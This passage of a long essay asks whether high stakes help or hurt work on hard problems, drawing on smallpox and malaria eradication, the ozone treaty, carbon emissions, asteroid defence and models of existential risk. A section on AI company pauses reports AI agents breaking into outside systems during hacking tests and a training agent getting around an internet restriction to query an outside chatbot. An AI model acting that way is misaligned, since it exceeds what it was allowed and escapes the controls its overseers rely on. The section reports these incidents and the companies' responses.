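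Parallel attempts can make up for much of the harm from choking under pressure. In the Indian experiment, people reached the "very good" level in 25.6% of games when the payment was low and in 6.3% when it was very high. If pressure harmed research teams just as badly, five independent teams, each with a 6.3% chance of success, would still have about a 28% chance that at least one succeeded. That is slightly better than the chance for one team under low pressure. Real teams are less independent. All six American candidates targeted the same protein on the surface of the virus, so they would probably all have failed if that had been the wrong target.

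The money also arrived when scientists knew how to use it, because earlier research on related coronaviruses had shown them how to hold that protein in the shape that produces a strong immune response. The high stakes brought in billions of dollars and made waste acceptable, but they could not have produced this knowledge within a few months.

### Pledges and pauses at AI companies

High stakes can also change how cautious an institution is. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause the development of its AI models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

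The same stakes might support either stopping or continuing. If a model could do enormous harm, a company has a strong reason to stop until the model is safe. But if the company expects a less careful competitor to overtake it, it may lose influence by stopping without making anyone safer. The argument for continuing is convenient for anyone who already wants to do so, so it deserves scrutiny.

OpenAI became more cautious that summer. In July a group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

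*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that in September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to that report, OpenAI then stopped the run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use in which they operate software tools. The Associated Press, however, linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

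Anthropic also paused some work, despite having dropped its pledge. At the end of August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

Both companies had long said that AI could be extremely dangerous, but the pauses came after particular failures that engineers could investigate and try to fix. That is closer to Weick's advice than a general alarm about the stakes would be. The pauses don't yet show that either company became more likely to make its models safe, because that depends on how its staff used the time.

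Competition remains a reason not to stop for long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. If competitors slowed down together, none would fall behind by being careful. At that point, however, the two companies had committed only to letting outside evaluators work inside them.

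## What do past technical problems with very high stakes show?

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are too recent to judge, but some older efforts against very large harms have run long enough to assess. Health workers eradicated smallpox but not malaria. Governments ended almost all use of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while carbon dioxide emissions kept rising. The stakes were enormous in all four cases, so high stakes can't explain why two efforts succeeded and two have so far fallen short.

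### Smallpox

Smallpox was a virus that passed directly from person to person. According to *40 Years without Smallpox*, it killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, although a vaccine had existed since Edward Jenner's work in 1796. Some countries got rid of the disease early, including the Soviet Union by 1936. In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of *eradication*, permanently reducing a disease to zero worldwide, but progress was slow. In 1967 smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people and killed about 2 million, according to a WHO estimate repeated in The Clinical Times.

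Many people in global health doubted that eradication could work, after campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had failed or run into trouble. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, an interview with the programme's director, Donald Henderson, recounts that in 1966 the WHO's member states approved $2.4 million a year for a ten-year plan with only two votes to spare. The whole campaign cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, by the Center for Global Development's figures, or roughly $300 million in all.

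The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of the population. From 1967 the programme relied more and more on *ring vaccination*. When health workers found a case, they isolated the patient, then traced, vaccinated and quarantined everyone who had been close to the patient. This worked because people usually fell ill about 12 days after catching smallpox and seldom infected anyone before then, and vaccination in the first few days could still protect them.

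If each patient would infect five others without intervention, an outbreak dies out only if a team prevents more than 80% of those infections. Preventing 85% reduces the number each patient infects to 0.75, so 100 new cases per round of infection shrink to about six after ten rounds. If the team prevents only 75%, each patient infects 1.25 others and the 100 cases grow to about 930. A modest improvement in the search for cases could therefore determine whether the outbreak ends.

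Better equipment also helped the smallpox campaign. The freeze-dried vaccine kept its strength for a month at 37°C, according to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*, so workers could carry it to villages without refrigeration. They applied it with a forked needle that held one drop between its prongs. *Smallpox Eradication*, an account of the African campaigns, reports that almost anyone could learn to use the needle in a few minutes and that more than 95% of vaccinations succeeded. A successful vaccination also left a visible mark on the skin, so even an untrained person could check the work.

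By late 1973 smallpox survived in only five countries. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980. But a participant in the eradication campaign wrote in Healio (2013) that it had won "by a very narrow margin", because political events outside its control could have ended it several times. He also thought smallpox was far easier to eradicate than any other disease. If he is right on both points, the campaign came close to failing even though it targeted the easiest disease to eradicate.

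### Malaria

When the WHO launched the Global Malaria Eradication Programme in 1955, malaria probably killed about as many people each year as smallpox, though few affected countries counted deaths well. The malaria campaign spent more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, over eight times the cost of eradicating smallpox.

A parasite causes malaria, and mosquitoes carry it between people. After biting someone, a mosquito often rests on an indoor wall, so the programme sprayed the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT. The parasite has to develop inside the mosquito for ten days or more before it can infect another person, and in that time the mosquito bites and rests repeatedly. If mosquitoes rest on sprayed walls four times in that period and each rest kills half of those still alive, about 6% live long enough to pass the parasite on. If they evolve resistance and each rest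 kills only 10%, about 66% do.

According to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*, the programme rid the developed countries of malaria by the end of the 1960s, and Brazil's cases fell from 6 million to 37,000. But only three African countries had even partial campaigns, because pilot projects suggested that the method would fail across most of the continent. In 1969 the WHO replaced eradication with the more modest aim of controlling the disease, and malaria later returned to many areas that had been free of it.

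Malaria spreads much more easily in tropical Africa than smallpox did. The main mosquitoes that carry it there live long and prefer to bite people, and in some places one case could lead to more than 100 others if nobody intervened. A programme in those places would have to prevent more than 99% of infections, compared with 80% in the smallpox example, and keep doing so for years.

Resistance made malaria eradication harder. Baird (2019), in *Essential guidance on malaria elimination in its history*, blames the Global Malaria Eradication Programme's heavy reliance on DDT and on one drug, chloroquine. By 1969 resistance to both had emerged, and after years of neglected research there was little to replace them with. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, recommend that future campaigns keep close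 links to research and use strategies that staff can adapt to local conditions.

The stakes may have contributed to these mistakes. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS*, a comparison of disease programmes, concludes that the campaign's humanitarian appeal and the resulting urgency led its planners to oversimplify and standardise it. This is some of the most direct evidence that high stakes can harm an effort, because it concerns a whole institution over many years rather than a student adding numbers for four minutes. But the judgement was made in hindsight, and the planners also hurried because mosquitoes had begun to resist DDT before 1955 and they hoped to finish before resistance spread. The smallpox programme also had great humanitarian appeal, yet its staff changed their methods as they learned.

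Malaria remains one of the world's deadliest infections. The ICIR's *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000* (2026) reports WHO estimates of 282 million cases in 2024, about 9 million more than in 2023, and 610,000 deaths, up from 598,000. About 95% of the deaths were in the WHO's African region. Of 53 countries that reported on the insecticides most common in mosquito nets, 48 had confirmed resistance to them. Spending on malaria in 2024 was $3.9 billion, less than half the target for 2025, according to TRT World's *New tools against malaria save 1M lives but threats persist, WHO says*.

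The WHO has certified 47 countries as free of malaria, including Egypt in 2024 and Georgia in 2025, and 25 countries now offer malaria vaccines, which did not exist during the first eradication campaign. Whether that campaign failed depends on how success is defined. It missed its stated goal of eradication, but it would count as a great success if the goal had been to end malaria in southern Europe.

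### Which features decided the result?

| | Smallpox | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Where the infection survives | People only | People and mosquitoes |
| How workers recognise it | A distinctive rash | A fever like many others, or no symptoms |
| Hidden infection | None | One common parasite can lie dormant in the liver for months |
| Main tools of the campaign | One dose of a long-lasting vaccine | Repeated spraying and drug treatment |
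| Resistance to those tools | None of importance | To both DDT and chloroquine |

*Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists most of the features in the smallpox column as reasons eradication succeeded. Because the two diseases differ in all of these features, comparing them can't show how much each one mattered. Other eradication campaigns help to separate the features' effects.

Yellow fever has had a good vaccine since the 1930s, and one dose usually protects for life. But the virus also lives in forest monkeys, so it could return to people even if health workers stopped every human case. Smallpox had no animal host, which helps explain why it was easier to eradicate than yellow fever. This doesn't explain why smallpox was easier to eradicate than malaria, because the main human malaria parasites don't depend on animals other than mosquitoes.

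Polio has no animal host and there are effective vaccines against it, but the global eradication campaign that began in 1988 still hasn't finished. Fewer than one infection in a hundred causes paralysis, so the virus can spread through a town before anyone notices. Health workers could identify smallpox cases by the rash and vaccinate the people around them, but a team that waits for a child to be paralysed by polio has already missed most of the infected people nearby.

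An investigator in 1966 could have learned nearly all of these features from a textbook. They don't include the death toll, so the investigator could have seen that smallpox was a better target than malaria without knowing which disease had killed more people.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer. From the 1930s, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, into refrigerators and later into spray cans, because these gases are stable, don't burn and aren't poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability was dangerous. CFCs survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

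- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Molina and Rowland had a mechanism for ozone loss but no observations of it, and manufacturers objected that the danger was hypothetical. The United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives each year's lowest reading in Dobson units, which measure the amount of ozone overhead. The reading fell from 194 in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. Nobody had predicted such a deep hole. The early models had left out the icy clouds of the Antarctic winter, which turn chlorine into more reactive forms.

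In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. These steps resemble what Karl Weick called small wins, since each agreement was useful by itself and made the next easier to reach.

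Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization estimate that countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly because CFCs already in the air last for decades. An international scientific assessment in 2022 projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. The full report of the next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) cites researchers who expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, about a century after Molina and Rowland's warning.

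Single years are a poor guide to this recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons in 1990–2010. On its own, the 2026 hole might suggest that the treaty had failed. It was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because strong, cold winds around Antarctica kept it open.

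### Carbon dioxide

Scientists knew that carbon dioxide could warm the planet long before anyone suspected CFCs of harming the ozone layer. Svante Arrhenius calculated the effect in the 1890s. Diplomats also copied the approach that had worked for ozone, with a general convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding targets in 1997. But annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen from about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 to a projected 38.2 billion in 2026, according to *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026).

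The 2026 figure is 0.4% lower than the year before. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists earlier declines in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998, 2009 and 2020, each of which followed an economic or political disruption and then reversed. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, will rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. The world can emit about 150 billion tonnes more before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

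One large difference between climate change and ozone depletion is the availability of substitutes. A refrigerator needs a fluid that evaporates and condenses at convenient temperatures, and CFCs were one choice among several. Burning coal, oil and gas always produces carbon dioxide, so avoiding it means replacing the fuels that still provide most of the world's energy.

Some substitutes for CFCs weren't ready when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said it could bring some to market in about five years if regulation created a demand for them. How tractable the problem was therefore depended partly on what governments were willing to require. The same may be true of clean energy, which became much cheaper after governments subsidised it. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce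 those too.

The *number of producers* matters because a treaty has to change what they do. A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. These companies could also expect to sell the replacements. Fossil fuels come from thousands of companies and many governments. Some of those governments get most of their income from the fuels and have nothing comparable to sell instead. Billions of people also burn fossil fuels in cars and stoves.

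This contrast can be overstated, since China alone produces 32% of fossil emissions and a few governments could do a great deal to reduce them. China's emissions are expected to fall by 0.9% in 2026, and India's to rise by 4.4%.

The difference in cost is just as large. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits more than a hundred times as large, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. At that ratio, the United States had good reason to act even if other countries didn't. The high stakes helped here by making a moderate cost easy to justify. A country that cuts its carbon emissions bears a much larger cost, and most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

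*Monitoring* differs less between carbon dioxide and CFCs than one might expect. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and its concentration will reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above the level before industrialisation. It is hard to trace to its source because forests and oceans also emit and absorb huge amounts, whereas CFCs have no important natural sources. When the atmospheric level of one CFC fell more slowly than expected after 2012, researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after the finding became public.

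The effort to cut carbon dioxide emissions hasn't succeeded so far, but it still could. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. Wind, solar power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand. If demand keeps growing at the same pace, their yearly expansion would have to be 50% larger to cover all of that growth, and larger still to make fossil fuel use fall. Corinne Le Quéré, one of the researchers behind these figures, thinks faster expansion could reverse the trend within a few years.

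### What four cases can and can't establish

The eradication of smallpox and the phase-out of most ozone-depleting chemicals each show that very large stakes do not make failure certain. Malaria and carbon dioxide emissions, which remain unsolved problems, each show that very large stakes do not guarantee success either.

All four cases are consistent with the weaker claim that high stakes make success *less likely*. Testing that claim requires comparing success rates for high-stakes and low-stakes problems, and all four cases have high stakes. Suppose people solve half of all high-stakes problems. High stakes would then be associated with a lower success rate if people solved 90% of low-stakes problems, but with a higher one if they solved 10%. The smallpox and ozone cases fit both possibilities equally well.

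The four cases don't give a useful success rate for high-stakes problems. They were chosen to pair a success with a failure because the contrast is instructive, so the success rate had to be 50%. Even if they had been a random sample, two successes out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 93% (95% confidence interval).

The cases aren't independent either. The organisers of the smallpox campaign had studied the failure of the malaria programme, and Malaria Consortium's *Lessons from the past* credits part of their success to that. The failure also nearly prevented the campaign, because it had made governments reluctant to fund another eradication attempt. Similarly, climate diplomats might have chosen a different kind of treaty if the ozone treaty had failed.

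A proper test would need many more problems. If the true success rates were 50% for low-stakes problems and 30% for high-stakes ones, a study would need about 93 problems of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to list the problems before knowing the outcomes and match the two groups so that they were equally hard in other respects. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of some other difficulty for an effect of stakes, since a heavier asteroid, for example, can do more damage but is also harder to move.

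### Which attempts people remember

People tend to remember successes more than failures, which can make high-stakes work look more promising than it is. Suppose 100 teams attempt important problems and 20 succeed. If later writers remember 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, they will know of 16 successes and 16 failures, and the success rate will look like 50% instead of 20%.

The list of campaigns to eradicate human diseases is short and fairly complete. Four came before smallpox, against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria, and none achieved its goal. Someone who knew only this in 1966 could have used Laplace's rule to give the next attempt a 1 in 6 chance. A history that mentions only smallpox suggests much better odds than the full list, which has one success among the first five attempts. But the 1 in 6 estimate doesn't account for smallpox's visible rash, stable vaccine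 and lack of an animal host, which were good reasons to expect that campaign to go better than the others.

The people who succeed also tend to write the histories. Leaders of the smallpox programme helped write the WHO's official 1988 account. It concentrates on 1967 to 1977, when they were in charge, and gives less attention to the national campaigns that had already freed many countries of the disease. Readers may conclude that a few determined people solved the problem in ten years, when earlier work had made it much smaller.

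People can also remember failures more easily than successes. Malaria still kills people and appears in the news every year, but nobody publishes an annual count of the deaths prevented by eradicating smallpox. Many people under forty have never heard an urgent warning about the ozone layer. A list of today's great problems leaves out those that earlier generations solved, like the easy ones among the 100 high-stakes problems in the earlier example. It isn't clear which tendency is stronger, and the answer may differ between historians and people who follow the news.

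### What would have happened anyway?

Even a complete list of successes and failures wouldn't show how much the deliberate work achieved. Measuring that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the work, which nobody can observe.

Suppose that smallpox killed 2 million people in 1967 and that no global campaign had followed. If deaths had stayed at that level, 94 million people would have died of it between 1980 and 2026. If national vaccination programmes had reduced deaths by 5% a year, the figure would be about 19 million, and at 10% a year, about 5 million. On these assumptions, the campaign saved between 5 and 94 million lives over that period, depending on how fast deaths would have fallen without it, which we can't determine from historical records.

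For ozone, researchers can at least calculate part of the treaty's effect from chemistry. The 2026 hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its largest. Paul Newman, who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak. His estimate probably understates the treaty's effect, because without the treaty companies would have kept making CFCs and the level would have kept rising. How fast it would have risen depends on economics and politics, so researchers can't calculate that from chemistry.

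The WHO's claim that malaria programmes have prevented 14 million deaths since 2000 depends on a similar comparison. Its estimates assume that, without the programmes, people would have kept dying at the same rate as in 2000. But some of the improvement came from better housing, growing cities and higher incomes. The real number could also be higher, because resistance to the older drugs was spreading and death rates might have risen without the programmes.

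The small fall in fossil emissions in 2026 is hard to attribute to deliberate work for the same reason. Oil accounts for roughly a third of those emissions, and the projected 1.9% fall in emissions from oil more than accounts for the entire decline. The Global Carbon Budget team thinks this was probably a short-term response to the conflict with Iran, which disrupted supplies and raised prices. Electric vehicles also reduced the demand for oil, and the high prices may have led more people to buy them. If emissions rise again once the conflict is over, it will be easier to tell how much of the fall was deliberate, though a recession or a cold winter could confuse the comparison.

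## Can action taken now reduce existential risks over long horizons?

It is hard to work out what the ozone treaty achieved, even with four decades of measurements. Choosing an action now to reduce a danger that may be decades or centuries away looks even harder. In June 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to develop this doubt into the strongest objection he could. They published their emails on the subject in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013).

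The objection is that people can rarely steer a specific distant event with a targeted action, because the action may have no lasting effect, miss its target or backfire. If so, someone worried about AI in the second half of this century shouldn't expect much from narrow projects such as mathematical research on Friendly AI. Improving institutions and decision-making in general would be more likely to help. The objection is about distance in time rather than the size of the stakes, but the two often go together because the largest estimates of stakes count people in the far future.

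### Sinick's cases

Sinick began with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that modelled population, pollution and resource use. Its authors were around 30 or younger, and he thought they had overlooked how people replace scarce materials with others. He concluded that the project had been bound to fail, and counted this against MIRI, whose staff were also young. Muehlhauser then asked whether the book had been wrong.

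Sinick reversed his view after reading most of the book. It discusses substitution at length, and its main claim is that society will probably collapse by 2100 if resource use keeps growing exponentially. He found that both critics and admirers had misrepresented it. But the book recommends no particular policies, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't show that people can use forecasts to change distant events.

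Svante Arrhenius's work on carbon dioxide is a better test. According to MIRI's summary of the project, scientists still use his equation relating temperature to carbon dioxide. However, he badly underestimated how quickly people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to benefit humanity. Anyone who had burned extra coal on his advice would have done harm. A targeted action requires being right about whether the effect will help or harm people, as well as about the physics.

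The mathematician Norbert Wiener tried to act on his forecast that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. He lobbied union leaders to resist automation. Sinick thought Wiener had ignored how markets adjust and had relied on a single line of argument. By 2013 little of what Wiener feared had happened, though MIRI acknowledged that it still might. Wiener also warned in 1960 that machines might do unintended damage too fast for people to stop them, but Sinick found this warning too vague to check.

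Sinick set other cases aside for various reasons:

- A 1975 study of nuclear reactors predicted one accident with core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The Three Mile Island accident came after only about 500, which had a 2.5% chance of happening if the rate was right. But the study hadn't covered that type of reactor, and it made many small technical predictions instead of a few important ones.
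- Leo Szilard kept his patent on the chain reaction secret from the Nazis. Sinick thought the danger was too obvious for this to count as foresight.
- China adopted its one-child policy to slow population growth. Fertility had already fallen from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, and Sinick couldn't tell whether the policy did more good than harm.
- The economist Lant Pritchett credited a think tank funded by the Ford Foundation with helping India recover from its 1991 financial crisis, a benefit he put in the trillions of dollars. The think tank had seemed useless for ten years. Sinick found no source that could confirm the story.

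MIRI published these findings early to get feedback, and said there were too few cases to support a confident conclusion. The cases are also poor evidence on the original question. Sinick found several forecasts and several actions, but hardly any case in which someone made a forecast decades ahead, acted on it and left records good enough to show the effect.

### How others replied

Sinick, writing as JonahS (2013), also asked for suggestions in an online post with the same title. Carl Shulman replied that many of the cases were famous because someone had been prescient or influential, so the ratio of successes to failures was almost meaningless, though systematic differences between successes and failures might still be informative. Sinick thought "meaningless" was too strong and said he wasn't simply counting cases. Shulman is right about the ratio, for the same reason that smallpox and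 ozone can't be used to estimate a success rate.

Readers suggested some failures. Nick Beckstead mentioned William Miller, whose followers prepared for Christ to return around 1843. Another reader pointed out that Albania had spent billions of dollars on bunkers against an invasion that never came. James Miller offered a success, Constantine's choice of an easily defended site for his new capital, Constantinople. Sinick doubted that such an old example was relevant. James Miller answered that age shouldn't matter if the question is whether our species can carry out long-term plans at all. But defenses are useful against many enemies, so Constantine didn't need to predict which one would come.

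One sceptic said he might reconsider if MIRI could show, with high confidence, that its research would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 10% to 1%. Shulman thought this standard was far too high. Astronomers had spent about $100 million tracking asteroids to remove at most a one-in-a-million risk. At that rate, removing nine percentage points of risk would be worth $9 trillion. He expected governments and large foundations to step in long before the evidence was that good.

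This shows that the sceptic's threshold was too high, but MIRI's research might still fail a lower one. His underlying objection was that he had no confidence any action would move the risk in a known direction. Asteroid trackers can answer that objection much better than AI researchers could in 2013.

### Asteroids

Asteroid defence is probably the best example of deliberate work against a long-horizon existential risk, though Sinick never investigated it. In 1998 NASA, with Congress's backing, set out to find at least 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. It reached that goal slightly late, announcing in 2011 that it had found about 93%. The share is now above 95%, and none of the asteroids found is on course to hit Earth in the next century.

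The survey reduced the estimated risk without changing any asteroid's path, because most of the asteroids that might have been on course to hit Earth turned out not to be. If the chance of one of these large asteroids hitting this century was 1 in a million, and astronomers have ruled out 95% of them, the remaining chance is about 1 in 20 million. If one had been on course, the survey would also have reduced the actual danger by giving people decades to respond.

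In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres by 2020. NASA missed that target and has found somewhat less than half. These asteroids are harder to find than those over a kilometre because they are much fainter and there are roughly 25,000 of them, compared with fewer than 1,000 of the larger ones. An impact from one could devastate a region but wouldn't threaten humanity's survival, so in this case the search is harder even though less is at stake.

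NASA tested asteroid deflection on 26 September 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. NASA had defined success as changing the orbital period by at least 73 seconds. The collision shortened the period, originally 11 hours 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. Debris flying off the surface added to the push, so the asteroid's speed changed several times as much as it would have from the spacecraft's momentum alone.

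The change in speed was still only about 2.7 millimetres per second. Applied along an asteroid's path around the Sun, such a push changes the length of its year, so the displacement keeps growing. It comes to very roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time:

- After 12 years, about 3,100 km
- After 40 years, about 10,200 km

Earth's radius is 6,400 km, and its gravity pulls in passing objects from somewhat further out. A single impact like DART's might not deflect an asteroid of this size far enough with the 12 years' warning the engineers had in the earlier example, but it probably would with 40. Starting early makes this problem easier because astronomers can calculate most asteroid orbits decades ahead. People trying today to influence the politics of 2066 can't make a similar calculation.

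DART is weaker evidence about the asteroids that matter most for human survival. An asteroid a kilometre wide has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same spacecraft would change its speed by less than a hundredth of a millimetre per second. DART is also weaker evidence about comets from the outer solar system, because they may arrive with little warning.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft, launched in October 2024, is due to reach Dimorphos at the end of 2026 to measure its mass and the damage from the collision. NASA has committed to launching an infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, by June 2028. It should detect dark asteroids that ordinary telescopes miss, and NASA expects it to reach the 140-metre target after ten years or more.

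Toby Ord, among others, worries that deflection research could make things worse, because someone might use the technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth. A push like DART's could do this only if the asteroid was already going to pass quite close, but a more powerful device could do it with more asteroids. The worry hardly applies to surveys, which account for most of the progress on asteroid risk so far.

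### What is one century of safety worth?

Even if people can reduce this century's risk, later dangers may destroy what they saved. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to work out how much this matters. Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

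*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4*v*. With a risk of 0.1%, it comes to 999*v*.

Suppose someone reduces this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected value of those that follow. The gain is therefore *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*, which does not depend on the level of risk.

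For example, halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.5*v*. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the gain is the same. In this model, a higher risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it, as people often assume it does, because a more dangerous world also has a shorter expected future to protect. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less in the more dangerous world, at 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

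Making the action more powerful helps less than one might expect. Even an action that cut a 20% risk by a tenth in *every* future century would be worth only five ninths of *v*. If the *n*th century is worth *n* times as much as this one, halving this century's 20% risk gains 2.5*v*.

The work can still be valuable, because *v* is the value of a whole century of human life. A project that halved the risk of extinction this century would be one of the best things anyone has ever done. But a project that reduced the risk by one part in a trillion would gain only a trillionth of *v*, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

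The result changes if humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a *time of perils*, a dangerous period followed by a much safer one. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000*v*. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, a gain of about 1,000*v*. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show how this gain depends on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk then falls.

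| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10*v* | 100*v* | 1,000*v* |
| 5 | 4.4*v* | 41*v* | 410*v* |
| 20 | 0.6*v* | 1.9*v* | 15*v* |
| 50 | 0.5*v* | 0.5*v* | 0.5*v* |

If existential risk is 20% per century for 50 centuries, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching the safe period, so that period adds almost no expected value.

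### Will the danger pass?

The gains are enormous only if risk falls soon and by a very large amount. Thorstad doubts that it will, because those who estimate a high risk today usually attribute it to new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. He considers three reasons to expect risk to fall anyway.

Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its own power, and Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who may yet acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how much such virtues could reduce existential risk. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so it might care up to twenty times as much about existential risk. But cutting that risk from 20% to 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold reduction. The comparison is loose, because caring twenty times as much could reduce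 risk by more or less than a factor of twenty. Still, Thorstad is right that nobody has explained how wisdom would produce such a large drop.

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose from a catastrophe, so a sensible society gradually shifts its spending to safety. In a simple version, risk is proportional to consumption divided by safety spending, so doubling consumption while quadrupling safety spending would halve the risk. Under suitable conditions, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero.

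Thorstad calls this probably the best argument for a time of perils, but he objects that engineered diseases and dangerous AI come from technology, not consumption. The model also assumes that society spends its money optimally, although each country has a reason to let others pay for safety, as with cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two worlds at once. But Ord puts all natural existential risks together at about 1 in 10,000 this century, and existential risk overall at 1 in 6. A disease or a hostile AI could spread to Mars. Settlements around distant stars would be harder for either to reach, but building them would take many millennia, and a dangerous period that lasted until then would not be short.

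Thorstad mentions another argument, that a very capable AI might itself manage the remaining risks, but leaves it for elsewhere. This is a large gap, because some people who expect a time of perils also expect AI to end it. But safety after this century would then depend on the AI having good goals, so the argument offers no reassurance to anyone who doubts that researchers can give it such goals.

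These objections are good reasons to doubt a time of perils, but a small probability of one is enough to change the result. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the case worth 1,000*v* and a 99% chance to constant risk, where the same action gains 0.5*v*. The average gain is about 10.5*v*, of which 10*v* comes from the unlikely case. That case stops mattering only when its probability falls well below 1 in 2,000, and arguments this informal can hardly justify a probability that low. A later version of the paper, Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), still concludes that high estimates of risk weaken the case for astronomical value, which is correct if the risk persists.

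### Effects that fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney examines the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on the far future. He treats whether an intervention succeeds separately from whether its success lasts. He notes that even experts forecast politics and economics badly. In one well-known study, their accuracy fell towards chance within five years but stayed somewhat above it. There is no comparable collection of forecasts for a century or more.

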